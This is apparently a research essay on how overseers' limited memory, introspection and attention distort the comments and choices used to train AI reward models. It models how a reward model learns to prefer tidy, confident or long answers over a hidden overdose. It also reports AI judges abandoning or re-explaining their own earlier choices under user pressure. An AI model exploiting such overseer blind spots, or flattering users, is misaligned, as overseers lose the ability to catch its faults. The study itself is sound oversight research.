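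### Is recall tuned to what matters?

The strongest theoretical reason to trust what comes to mind is that memory may have adapted to bring up what people need. The psychologists John Anderson and Lael Schooler argued this in 1991. They studied newspaper headlines, speech to children and email, and found that a word or a correspondent was more likely to appear again if it had appeared often or recently. People's memory improves with frequency and recency in much the same way. On this account, people mostly forget what they are unlikely to need soon.

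If this is right, an overseer's comments should be a good guide to common faults. But a fault she meets once in a thousand answers should be less likely to come to mind, however much harm it does. Anderson and Schooler's account concerns how likely a memory is to be needed, and doesn't by itself imply that rare disasters get extra priority.

Falk Lieder, Thomas Griffiths and Ming Hsu supplied this in 2018. They argued that someone with time to consider only a few possible outcomes should think disproportionately about extreme ones, because leaving those out could badly distort a decision. In a simple form of their model, the probability that outcome $o$ comes to mind is

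$$q(o) \propto p(o)\,|u(o) - \bar u|,$$

where $p(o)$ is how likely the outcome is, $u(o)$ is how good or bad it is, and $\bar u$ is the average. Suppose that one answer in two is too long and one in a thousand contains an overdose, but that the overdose is 1,000 times as far from average as excess length. The products are 0.5 and 1, so the overdose should come to mind twice as often. An overseer whose memory worked like this would be a much better guide to importance than the first premise suggests.

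In this formula, as in Wlezien's, what people think of or mention depends on importance multiplied by something else, such as how common a fault is or how bad it is at the moment. If the model were accurate, a developer could work out how much a fault matters by dividing how often overseers think of it by how often it occurs. In the example, that gives 1 for length and 1,000 for the overdose. But the developer would need to know how often overdoses occur, and couldn't learn that from overseers' comments if overseers are missing overdoses.

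Both accounts also depend on experience, and oversight provides little of the right kind. A pharmacist may hear when a patient comes to harm, but an overseer who misses an overdose in an answer usually never finds out, so nothing teaches her to think of doses next time. She does learn that long answers take up her afternoon. Even if her memory perfectly reflects the consequences she experiences, it could be a poor guide to the consequences for users.

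Even perfect tuning can't help with a kind of failure she has never imagined, because her estimate of $p(o)$ is in effect zero, and zero multiplied by an enormous harm is still zero. Slovic and colleagues quote Robert Kates's 1962 research on people living on flood plains, which described the "inability of individuals to conceptualize floods that have never occurred". The worst flood these people had recently lived through seemed to set the limit on what they worried about, even though they had a great deal at stake, knew that floods happen, and only had to imagine a bigger one.

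Experts can have the same difficulty. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10 airliner, which failed in several early flights. Its designers hadn't realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. They surely knew how bad a crash would be, but that didn't lead them to think of this cause. Similarly, an overseer may know that an AI agent must not leak a customer's data and still not think to check whether it has put the data in a file name.

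However, people can easily think of things that have never happened if someone has described them vividly. Slovic and colleagues recount how the leading researchers on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms) raised the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape. Scarier scenarios got more publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical. Overseers who have read dramatic stories about AI might likewise report signs of rebellion in harmless answers and overlook a more serious fault that nobody has written about.

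These adaptive accounts therefore give a developer some reason to trust comments about faults that overseers meet often, and about rarer faults whose consequences they have seen firsthand. The fault-tree experiment gives reason for caution even with these comments, because mechanics with 15 years of experience had every opportunity to learn which faults stop a car and still moved less than half of the missing share to "other". In 2010 Bond, Carlson and Keeney tested ways of prompting people for more objectives, but prompting people to search their memory harder can only bring up what is already in it.

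## Whether the reasons people give match what moved their judgement

Even when an overseer notices a fault, remembers it and writes it down, it may not be the reason for her rating. Suppose she gives the painkiller answer three out of five and writes "Far too long", and the developer takes the comment as the reason for the score. She might have marked the answer down because its tone annoyed her, or because a much better answer came just before it, and then looked for something sensible to write. Her comment would still describe the answer accurately, but it wouldn't explain her rating.

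### Explanations that anyone could have given

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. When asked why they liked something, people work out what would plausibly make a person like it and give that as their reason, though to them this feels like introspection.

The psychologists Nisbett and Bellows tested this on women who read the file of a woman applying to be a counsellor at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details independently. Four were details that the file either included or left out: that the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her. Readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and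 flexible the applicant was, then said how much each detail had influenced each judgement.

Different readers saw different files, so the researchers could calculate each detail's real effect by comparing ratings with and without it. They also asked outsiders, who had seen no file, to guess how each detail would affect such judgements. The table gives correlations.

| Judgement | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses |
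|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Liking | −.31 | .89 |

Nisbett and Bellows's readers were right about what had influenced their judgements of intelligence, but so were the outsiders (.98). On the other three judgements, the readers' reports were almost unrelated to the real effects, though they resembled the outsiders' guesses. The readers therefore seem to have relied on common beliefs about what makes a person seem clever or likeable.

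Each of these correlations rests on only five details, so the low ones are too imprecise to show that the readers had no insight. They also compare averages, which could hide individual readers who knew what had swayed them. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) objects that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants' guesses about what the experimenters wanted could explain the new data. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, but add that their own predictions were no better than the participants' reports.

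Their test of awareness is still useful to a developer. They propose that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than a guess by someone who has just a general description of the situation. A developer could ask people who haven't seen the answers what overseers will dislike about them. If those guesses predict the ratings as well as the overseers' comments do, the comments add nothing. The likelihood ratio for mention imposes a similar condition.

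Nisbett and Wilson expect people to report an influence correctly when it is easy to notice and a plausible cause, and when few other plausible causes are present. They expect people to overlook things that didn't happen. An overseer who feels uneasy because an answer never asks for a child's weight may instead blame the answer's length, which is visible. They also expect people to overlook the mechanics of judging, such as the order of the options, so an overseer who tends to favour the answer on the right would not mention its position in a comment. When 52 shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings, they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

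### What people can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that people report some things well and others badly, and that a model of memory can predict which. People can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory, which holds only a few items. Someone who thinks aloud as she works just puts those items into words. If she reports later, she has to retrieve them from long-term memory, which is slower and less reliable. If she is asked about something she never attended to, she can only infer an answer.

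Ericsson and Simon argue that many of the studies in the 1977 review asked participants for information they never had, or asked too late for them to remember it. For example, a woman who has read only one version of a job file can't remember how her judgement differed from that of people who read another version, because she never made the comparison.

In 1931 the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord in motion. Most then thought of tying a weight to a cord and swinging it, but fewer than a third reported that the hint had helped, even when questioned persistently. Nisbett and Wilson think this shows how little people know about their own thinking. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution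 in more than one step did report the hint. Those who didn't report it said the solution had come all at once, so they may have had no intermediate thoughts to remember.

When people say what they are doing while they do it, their words closely match their actions. In a card-sorting experiment by Dulany and O'Connell, participants put the card where they had said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. But sorting cards by a rule is much simpler than judging medical advice, and the participants had the rule in mind at the time.

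Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and how they evaluate things, and Ericsson and Simon expect people to be able to report just these things. Both accounts therefore suggest that an overseer can reliably say that she found the third paragraph repetitive. She is less reliable when she says that the repetition lowered the answer's score by two points.

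Neither account gives a developer much reason to assume that what an overseer leaves out is irrelevant. Ericsson and Simon say that people report less when a task is demanding, and that highly practised steps stop passing through short-term memory. A pharmacist who has checked doses for twenty years may have nothing to say about how she does it. Ericsson and Simon also quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who wrote that a record of someone thinking aloud is "relatively reliable only for what it positively contains". So even the leading defenders of verbal reports would reject the half of the third premise that treats silence as evidence of irrelevance.

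### Recovering the weights from ratings

To check a stated reason, a researcher has to find out what really moved the rating. The usual method is *regression*, which fits a formula to many ratings by the same person:

$$s_j = a + \sum_k b_k x_{jk} + e_j$$

Here $s_j$ is the rating of answer $j$, $x_{jk}$ is the level of feature $k$ in that answer, and $e_j$ is the error, the part of the rating that the formula does not explain. The researcher chooses $a$ and the weights $b_k$ to minimise the sum of the squared errors. Each $b_k$ is then an estimate of a judgement weight.

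Suppose an overseer rates four versions of the painkiller answer. She gives 5 to both short versions and 3 to both long ones, although one version of each length contains the wrong dose. Her judgement weights are −2 for length and 0 for the dose. If she says that accuracy matters most to her, her stated weights don't match her judgement weights. The regression doesn't show whether she missed the error or saw it and didn't mind.

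What seems to have moved a judgement also depends on which features the researcher has measured. If long answers tend to repeat themselves and the researcher measures only length, they will attribute the effect of repetition to length. To separate the two, the researcher needs some long answers without repetition and some short ones with it.

In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed studies that compared stated weights with judgement weights. Most participants were clinical psychologists who diagnosed patients from test scores or stockbrokers who assessed shares. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, and the reviewers concluded that people had poor insight into their own judgements. Nisbett and Wilson found it more striking that almost all the studies showed at least some correspondence. They attributed this to training, because a clinician who remembers the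 textbook could state the official weights before seeing any patients. To rule this out, they suggested checking whether the weights she reports afterwards predict her judgements better than the weights she gives in advance or expects a colleague to use.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites the 1971 review and a 1992 study by Reilly and Doherty to support the view that people have real but partial insight into their own judgement, and that this insight depends on how researchers measure it. The weights a person states can also differ from those her judgements reflect because she judges inconsistently, or because the researcher's measure of "accuracy" doesn't match what she means by the word.

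Overseers with written guidelines are in much the same position as the clinicians. If the guidelines put accuracy first, an overseer will probably say that she does too, whether or not she rates that way.

### Reasons for choices that people didn't make

People sometimes explain choices they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, secretly swapped some of the choices, and asked for reasons. According to *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), participants noticed only 13 per cent of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed and confident reasons for preferring faces they had rejected. Psychologists call this *choice blindness*. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

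Wu tried the same trick on people doing an overseer's job. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better answer in 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After each of ten choices, they saw a new page with one answer, described as the one they had selected, and were asked to justify choosing it. On four of those pages, the answer was the one they had rejected.

Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9 per cent, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. Wu's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 6 to 14 per cent, but it treats each person's four swaps as independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger.

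Wu then used language models, with manual checks, to trace what each justification was about.

| Justification | Number | Share of swaps |
|---|---|---|
| Said that the answer was the wrong one | 18 | 9.0% |
| Drew on the answer originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Drew on the rejected answer | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to trace | 71 | 35.5% |

The 42 justifications that drew on the rejected answer can't be the real reasons for the choice. For example, one participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Wu then showed them the other answer, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, and they praised it as "specific and accurate". But 69 justifications drew on the chosen answer, even though it was no longer on the screen. So among participants who didn't suspect the swap, 62 per cent of the justifications specific enough to trace could have been honest reasons.

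Overseers may invent comments less often than Wu's experiment suggests. Its participants had to write something, while an overseer with nothing to say can usually leave the box empty. The participants also agreed with the data set's existing choices only 56.1 per cent of the time, so many may have had no strong preference.

The result is also stronger evidence about comments than about choices. When Wu trained reward models on data with deliberately reversed choices, the models got worse but lost little accuracy on the standard test. However, participants made their choices before the swap, and failing to notice it doesn't mean the original choice was wrong.

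Developers could use AI judges instead of people. Wu tested fifteen language models from 2024 and 2025. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice, and Wu then replied as though it had chosen the other one. Nine models accepted this in at most 1.5 per cent of trials, and the other six did so in 4.1 to 33.0 per cent.

The models had an easier task than the people, because their first reply was still in the conversation. When Wu had them give only a choice in that reply, without an explanation, four of the fifteen accepted the false claim significantly more often. For DeepSeek-R1, the rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still corrected Wu almost every time. But when Wu described the model's choice correctly, argued that the other answer was much better and suggested reconsidering, the median model gave in 91.4 per cent of the time. A developer who asks an AI judge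 to explain its choice may therefore get a reason that fits the latest message better than the original judgement.

### When explaining a judgement changes it

Writing a comment can also change the judgement it is meant to explain. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students gave their preferences among brands of strawberry jam. Those who had analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert tasters than those who hadn't. JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making* reports the researchers' explanation that introspection probably made these students focus on salient but irrelevant features.

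In a second experiment, 243 students chose courses. Those who analysed their reasons and those who evaluated every attribute of every course made choices that agreed less with expert opinion. Wilson and Schooler suggest that evaluating so many attributes made the students' judgements more moderate, so they distinguished less between the courses.

A student who disagrees with experts about jam isn't necessarily wrong, because her choice only has to suit her own taste. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, therefore used people's own later satisfaction as the standard. They showed 43 female students two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters, such as one of a cat on a rope. About half of the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about their studies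 and career plans. All the students then rated the posters and privately chose one to take home.

Twenty of the 21 students in the comparison group took a painting, but only 14 of the 22 who had written reasons did. When an experimenter phoned about 25 days later, the students who had written reasons were less satisfied with their posters. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people think of reasons that are plausible and easy to put into words, then adopt the attitude those reasons imply. For example, someone who likes a Monet may find it hard to say why but easy to say that a haystack is a dull subject, so she chooses another poster and regrets it weeks later, when those reasons have faded.

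The experiment was small, and people who know a subject well may be less susceptible. In an earlier study by Wilson and two other researchers, people who knew little about politics changed their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, but knowledgeable people didn't.

This makes agreement between comments and scores harder for a developer to interpret. If the form asks for a comment before the score, an overseer who writes "far too long" may lower the score to match. Her comment would then accurately explain the score, but only because writing it had changed the score. Explaining can also help her judge, for example if she goes back to the eleventh paragraph to find evidence for her complaint.

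### What people asked for and what they rewarded

The best evidence on real chatbot ratings comes from Chen and colleagues' analysis of PRISM, a public data set from late 2023 in which people from many countries talked to 21 language models. Participants first used sliders to rate how important seven attributes of an AI's responses were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. In each conversation, up to four models answered the same opening message, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Participants also wrote open feedback after each conversation. The analysis covers 1,396 people and 29,347 rated answers.

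Chen and colleagues estimated the judgement weights by adding three terms to the kind of regression described above:

$$s_j = \sum_k b_k x_{jk} + C_j + M_j + P_j + e_j$$

Each weight $b_k$ now describes the participants as a whole. The term $C_j$ is the same for every answer in a conversation and absorbs everything they share, including the prompt and the person. The terms $M_j$ and $P_j$ account for which model wrote the answer and where it appeared on the screen. The weights therefore measure how the rating varies with each feature $x$ among answers to the same prompt. The table shows some of the weights, in rating points per standard deviation of the feature.

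| Feature | Weight |
|---|---|
| Length | 5.56 |
| Relevance to the prompt | 3.69 |
| Refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | 1.93 |
| Coherence | 1.58 |
| Cautionary phrases | 0.05 |

Length had the largest weight, but the survey hadn't asked about it. Length might also have the largest weight in other preference data sets where longer answers tend to win. The answers here were short, with a median of 57 words, and a length limit cut off 12.9 per cent of them mid-sentence. People who preferred the longer of two such answers might still object to a 900-word answer about a painkiller.

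#### Stated priorities

If people know what they value, those who call an attribute important should reward it more. Chen and colleagues tested this by replacing each weight $b_k$ with $b_k + \gamma_k S_{ik}$, where $S_{ik}$ is how important person $i$ said attribute $k$ was, relative to the other six. If the prediction holds, $\gamma_k$ should be positive. When the researchers measured the attributes from the text of the answers, the average $\gamma$ was 0.09, which is not significantly different from zero ($p = 0.30$).

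This may reflect crude text measures rather than poor self-insight. For "factual and informative", for example, Chen and colleagues counted numbers and capitalised words, and this count had almost no relation to how factual participants found an answer. When they instead measured each attribute by how *other* participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, the average $\gamma$ rose to 0.93 ($p < 0.001$). It was −0.06 when they deliberately matched priorities with the wrong attributes. So people who said they cared about safety tended to give higher ratings to models that others found safe.

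The stated priorities were therefore informative, although a developer who tried only the text measures would have missed this. However, the second measure describes a model's general reputation among participants, so it can't show whether people who value factual answers notice a false statement in a particular answer.

#### Requests about length

Chen and colleagues used a set of rules to find requests about length in the open feedback. The rules detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7 per cent of participants, and at least one for longer or more detailed answers from 24 per cent. This suggests that most people never mentioned length, the feature with the largest weight in their ratings.

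But the rules missed most requests about length. An independent coder read a sample of the feedback and found that the rules had caught an estimated 22 per cent of requests for shorter answers and 18 per cent of requests for longer ones. About a quarter of the requests they flagged were mistakes. These figures imply roughly four times as many requests of either kind as the rules flagged, though the estimates are imprecise. Participants may therefore have seemed to say little about length largely because the rules missed their requests. A developer who processes comments automatically could miss remarks in the same way and conclude that people don't care about the subject.

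The requests that the rules did catch helped predict participants' length weights. Each participant's score was the share of her other conversations in which she asked for shorter answers, minus the share in which she asked for longer ones. A score one standard deviation higher went with a length weight 0.78 points lower. The link also held when the researchers used only earlier conversations to predict later ratings. Relative priorities among the seven attributes added no detectable information about the length weight.

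A developer could still misread such a request. Since the average length weight was 5.56, someone one standard deviation above the average score still rewarded longer answers, by about 4.8 points. If the relationship is linear, even someone who had asked for shorter answers in half of her other conversations would reward length by roughly two points. A learner that treated "too long" as a general preference for shorter answers would probably get the sign of her length weight wrong. Her complaints are better evidence that she rewards length less than other people do.

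Requests also failed to explain the ratings they accompanied, though they were a better guide to participants' general preferences. A request about length had no detectable link with the length weight in the same conversation ($p = 0.54$). One possible reason is that participants wrote their feedback after the whole conversation, when they may have been thinking of later answers. Another is that a single request depends heavily on what was wrong that day, whereas repeated requests show a lasting preference.

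#### Reasons for particular choices

Participants also rated how much each of the seven attributes had mattered in choosing their favourite answer. These ratings were only weakly associated with the measured features of the text (0.03 for the matching feature and 0.05 for length, on a standardised scale). They were much more strongly associated (0.55) with how well the participant thought the answer did on the same attribute. Ericsson and Simon would expect this, since people can report their evaluations better than what caused them. But participants answered both sets of questions together and in similar words, which probably inflated the agreement.

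Participants also perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. Someone who writes "more informative" may therefore be describing her impression truthfully without knowing that length contributed to it. A developer who searched such comments for the word "long" would miss the effect of length.

#### Predicting the next choice

If people's remarks reveal what they reward, those remarks should help predict their choices. A model that treated everyone alike ranked 65.8 per cent of pairs of answers correctly. Adding each person's requests and other concrete feedback from their other conversations raised this by 0.13 percentage points. Using a better model, without any personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

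The gain is small partly because the rules missed so many requests and each person had only about six conversations. Chen and colleagues estimate that people really differ in how they weigh length. If the weights follow a bell curve, the estimates imply that about one person in eleven prefers shorter answers, all else being equal. But weights estimated from two halves of the same person's conversations had almost no correlation (0.02), so the data can't show who these people are.

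### When comments and ratings agree but both are wrong

The PRISM results support listening to what people volunteer. The survey's designers left length off their list, much as business students left out objectives that mattered to them, but some participants raised it themselves. Their requests predicted something about their ratings that the sliders didn't. A developer relying on the sliders alone would have learned almost nothing about length, the feature with the largest weight.

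However, this was a test against judgement weights, not importance. PRISM shows that people rewarded longer answers, but not whether they would have done so after checking the facts in them. Some of the extra length presumably contained useful information, but some may only have made an answer look thorough, and people who realised this might no longer want to reward it.

The difference matters most for the painkiller answer. An overseer who missed the decimal point can still know exactly what moved her judgement. She may take off two points for length and none for the wrong dose, and report this accurately in her comments. Comparing her comments with her scores would not reveal the error. The developer would have to compare her scores with those she gives after someone has pointed it out.

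## How limited attention distorts a learned reward

A developer who distrusts overseers' comments could learn from their choices alone. That would prevent false labels like the one that followed from the remark about colour, but an overseer's choices, like her comments, don't reflect what she failed to notice. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, works out what a reward model learns from such choices. The learned reward can be wrong even with unlimited choices and no comments, so step (4) of the argument doesn't depend on comments.

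### Close differences and hidden differences

The *log odds* of a choice are the logarithm of the chance that the overseer picks A divided by the chance that she picks B. Log odds of 0 mean an even split, and log odds of 1 mean that she picks A 73 per cent of the time. In the Bradley–Terry model, the log odds equal $\beta$ times the difference in reward, and $\beta$ is the same for every comparison. Xing lets it vary and adds a second term:

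$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta^*$$

Here $\Delta^*$ is the true difference in reward, which reflects the importance of the features rather than their salience. The multiplier $\beta \ge 0$ is her attention to this comparison. The default $\eta$ is whatever pushes her towards one option regardless of its merit, such as its position on the screen or a salient feature.

The formula comes from *rational inattention*, a theory in economics in which information takes effort to acquire and people acquire only as much as seems worthwhile. If each unit of information takes effort $\kappa$, attention is $1/\kappa$. An error that takes arithmetic to find has a high $\kappa$, so it gets little attention. Xing uses the theory to motivate the formula but doesn't derive it in full, so the results apply to overseers only as far as the formula describes their attention.

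Suppose two answers about the painkiller differ only in how often they tell the child to rest, and the better one is worth 0.1 more. With attention of 1, the log odds are 0.1 and overseers choose the better answer 52 per cent of the time. Now suppose the answers differ only in the dose, which one gets right and the other makes ten times too large. The correct answer is worth 5 more, but the error is so hard to spot that attention is 0.02, and the log odds are again 0.1. Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the answers are close in value, like the first, from those that are hard because the difference is hidden, like the second. A Bradley–Terry reward model treats both alike, so it learns that a tenfold overdose matters about as much as repeating the advice to rest.

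A default preference for tidy answers makes the second case worse. If the answer with the wrong dose is tidier, and tidiness adds 0.5 to the log odds that an overseer chooses it, those log odds become 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, and about 60 per cent of overseers would choose the overdose.

### Every majority correct, but the ranking wrong

When attention differs between comparisons, the fitted rewards can put options in the wrong order even if most overseers choose correctly every time. Xing shows this with three options whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0.

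In this example, answers B and C share a layout, but C lacks a warning that B includes, and the omission is obvious side by side. Answer A is the best of the three but has a completely different layout, so comparing it with either of the others takes careful reading. The attention levels below are Xing's, where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number and there are no defaults.

| Comparison | True difference | Attention | Log odds | Fitted difference |
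|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon$ | $-2\varepsilon/3$ |
| A over C | 2 | $\varepsilon/2$ | $\varepsilon$ | $8\varepsilon/3$ |
| B over C | 1 | $5\varepsilon$ | $5\varepsilon$ | $10\varepsilon/3$ |

All three log odds are positive, so the majority is right in every comparison. But no set of scores can reproduce all three log odds, because if A beats B by $\varepsilon$ and B beats C by $5\varepsilon$, the scores would have A beating C by $6\varepsilon$, and the actual log odds are only $\varepsilon$.

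Developers fit a score anyway. When the log odds are small and each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit is very nearly a least-squares fit. With C's score set to 0, it chooses the scores $x$ for A and $y$ for B that minimise

$$(x - y - \varepsilon)^2 + (x - \varepsilon)^2 + (y - 5\varepsilon)^2.$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $2x - y = 2\varepsilon$ and $2y - x = 4\varepsilon$, so $x = 8\varepsilon/3$ and $y = 10\varepsilon/3$. The fit therefore ranks B, the second-best answer, first. It spreads the discrepancy of $5\varepsilon$ evenly over the three pairs, and the resulting shift of $5\varepsilon/3$ in each pair is enough to reverse the narrow result between A and B.

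Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a theorem that explains the reversal without the approximation. If all pairs appear equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their average win rate against the others, a voting rule called the Borda count. With $\varepsilon = 0.4$, A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but beats C 88 per cent of the time, because its advantage over C is easy to see. B's average is therefore 64 per cent, which ranks it first.

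By the same rule, the error disappears once $\varepsilon$ exceeds about 0.63, at which point A beats B 65 per cent of the time. It also depends on which comparisons the developer collects. In the least-squares version, A comes first if overseers compare A with B more than twice as often as they compare each of the other pairs. But a developer who doesn't know the true rewards can't tell that this pair needs more comparisons, and collecting more of all three pairs in equal numbers only makes the wrong ranking more certain.

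### What a cycle test can and can't detect

If each option has a single score, the log odds around a loop, from A to B, B to C and C back to A, must sum to zero, just as the climbs and descents on a walk cancel out if it ends where it began. In the three-option example, the sum is $\varepsilon + 5\varepsilon - \varepsilon = 5\varepsilon$. Xing proves that a single score can reproduce the log odds exactly if and only if they sum to zero around every loop.

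If attention is the same for every comparison and there are no defaults, the data pass the test and the learned reward is the true reward multiplied by $\beta$. This scaling is harmless because the scale of a reward has no meaning. Unequal attention generally makes the data fail the test.

However, data can also pass the test when the reward is badly wrong. Suppose overseers like a confident tone, and each answer has a fixed appeal $b$ because of it. The default between two answers is then $b_A - b_B$, and the score

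$$r = \beta R^* + b$$

fits the choices perfectly, where $R^*$ is the true reward. If a careful answer has a true reward of 2 and no appeal, and a confident but wrong one has a true reward of 0 and an appeal of 3, then with attention of 1 they score 2 and 3. Every loop sums to zero, and the reward model has learned to prefer confidence.

Consistent neglect of a feature also passes the cycle test. If overseers always give doses a tenth of the attention they give length, their choices fit a score that overweights length tenfold. This is the distortion described in step (4). A cycle test cannot reveal it, because the test detects only attention that varies between comparisons. It therefore misses the neglect of features that are hard to see in every comparison, as misplaced decimal points usually are.

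### Cycles in Chatbot Arena

Xing looked for cycles in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The data contained 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31 per cent of the votes, and pairs of models with fewer than 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group that remained had 32 models and 74 pairs, with 15,001 votes.

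Even the best-fitting single score per model left 4.2 per cent of the squared log odds unexplained. Random variation would produce some cycles even if a single score per model were correct, so Xing simulated 2,000 data sets in which it was. The unexplained share averaged 2.5 per cent in the simulations and exceeded 3.5 per cent in only one data set in twenty ($p = 0.008$ for the real votes). The result also held with thresholds of 50 and 200 votes per pair, but counting ties as half a win for each model weakened it to $p = 0.06$.

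The votes therefore contain real but small cycles. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that using a single score loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison, where a vote can carry at most one bit.

Limited attention is only one possible cause of the cycles. Mixing votes from many people and many kinds of prompts can also create them, even if everyone reads carefully. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), cycles also arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. One model might beat a second on accuracy, the second might beat a third on clarity, and the third might beat the first on tone.

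Results for different kinds of prompts offer a little support for the attention account. The cyclic share was highest for coding prompts, at 8.1 per cent compared with 4.5 per cent expected by chance, though the difference wasn't significant ($p = 0.088$). For creative writing it was 4.1 per cent compared with 2.9 per cent. Xing expected this order because code is harder to evaluate. But mathematical prompts showed no excess, even though checking a calculation also takes effort. The data for each kind of prompt were too sparse to be conclusive.

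A consistent preference for salient features may have affected the votes much more than the cycles suggest. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) controlled for the length and formatting of answers in Chatbot Arena, and the ranking of models changed. The platform's website, Arena, describes length as the dominant style factor and formatting as secondary. As with the PRISM ratings, we can't tell from the votes how much of length's effect came from useful information and how much from appearance.

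### Why choices alone can't separate the causes

Suppose overseers choose answer A over answer B 55 per cent of the time, a log odds of 0.2. At least three explanations fit this result equally well.

| Explanation | True difference | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but this is hard to see | 5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| A is much worse, but it looks better | −5 | 0.04 | 0.4 |

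Xing proves that for any proposed true rewards and attention levels, some defaults reproduce the observed choices exactly. The choices alone therefore can't determine the rewards or the attention levels. If the developer can rule out defaults, the choices show which option in each pair is better, but not by how much.

The result applies an older one to comparisons. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone doesn't uniquely determine what an agent wants and how it makes decisions. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The developer has to add assumptions about what people want or how they go wrong, and can't derive these from the behaviour.

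A more flexible reward model doesn't help either. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) presents a preference model with one part for ordinary scores and another for cycles. Such a model could describe the Chatbot Arena votes better, but that wouldn't establish what the voters would have preferred if they had noticed everything.

As with comments, the developer needs evidence from outside the judgements. Xing suggests using response times and tests this on data from an earlier experiment, in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so the true difference was known. The choices carried a good deal of information about which bar was closer (0.33 bits each) but almost none about how much closer it was (0.0001 bits). Response times carried 0.035 bits about the size of the difference, because people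 took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

*Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses the same link between fast choices and strong preferences to learn rewards from fewer comparisons. But response times could mislead when a fault is hidden. The people judging bars knew what to look for and took longer when they couldn't see it. An overseer who never suspects a dosing error may reject the longer answer in two seconds, and her speed would suggest that she strongly prefers the answer with the overdose.

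The experiment also gives direct evidence that people differ in how well their choices track the truth. The multiplier $\beta$ varied sixfold, from 0.45 to 2.70, among people doing the same simple task, though $\beta$ reflects effort and eyesight as well as attention. Looking at a bar for an extra second was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, about the same as moving the bar one step closer to the target on the experimenters' scale. Looking longer may have led people to favour the bar, or they may have looked longer because they were already about to choose it.

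### A tenth of the attention needs a hundred times the labels

If there are no defaults, even inattentive overseers choose the better option slightly more than half the time, so a developer could hope to find it by collecting more choices. Xing calculates how many this takes. Suppose one answer is better by a known amount $\delta$, the developer knows the level of attention, and the only question is which answer is better. To get this right with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, the number of independent choices $n$ must satisfy

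$$n \ge \frac{4(1 - 2\alpha)^2}{\beta^2\delta^2}.$$

Halving attention roughly quadruples the number of choices needed, because it halves the signal in each choice while the noise stays about the same, and the number needed to average out noise grows with the square of the noise-to-signal ratio. For an error rate of 5 per cent and a dosing error worth 5 points, attention of 0.01 requires at least 1,296 choices and attention of 0.001 at least 129,600, while no number is enough at zero attention.

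By the same arithmetic, if an overseer takes three times as long to read each comparison and gives it ten times as much attention, each of her choices is worth about a hundred hasty ones. Attention may not rise that much with time, but when it starts very low, a developer should be willing to pay a lot for a modest improvement.

The square law also undermines a common way of choosing which comparisons to collect. A developer might favor comparisons that split overseers evenly, because these are the most informative under the Bradley–Terry model. But overseers can also split evenly because none of them can see the difference, in which case their choices are random and reveal nothing about the reward. Selecting comparisons this way could use up the budget on hidden differences without making them any easier to see.

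The formula also assumes that overseers have no default preference for either answer. Suppose the answer with the overdose is tidier and overseers lean towards it by 0.5. At attention of 0.01, the correct dose shifts their preference the other way by only 0.05, so most overseers choose the overdose. Collecting 129,600 choices would confirm this majority beyond doubt.

### When the system can hide the fault

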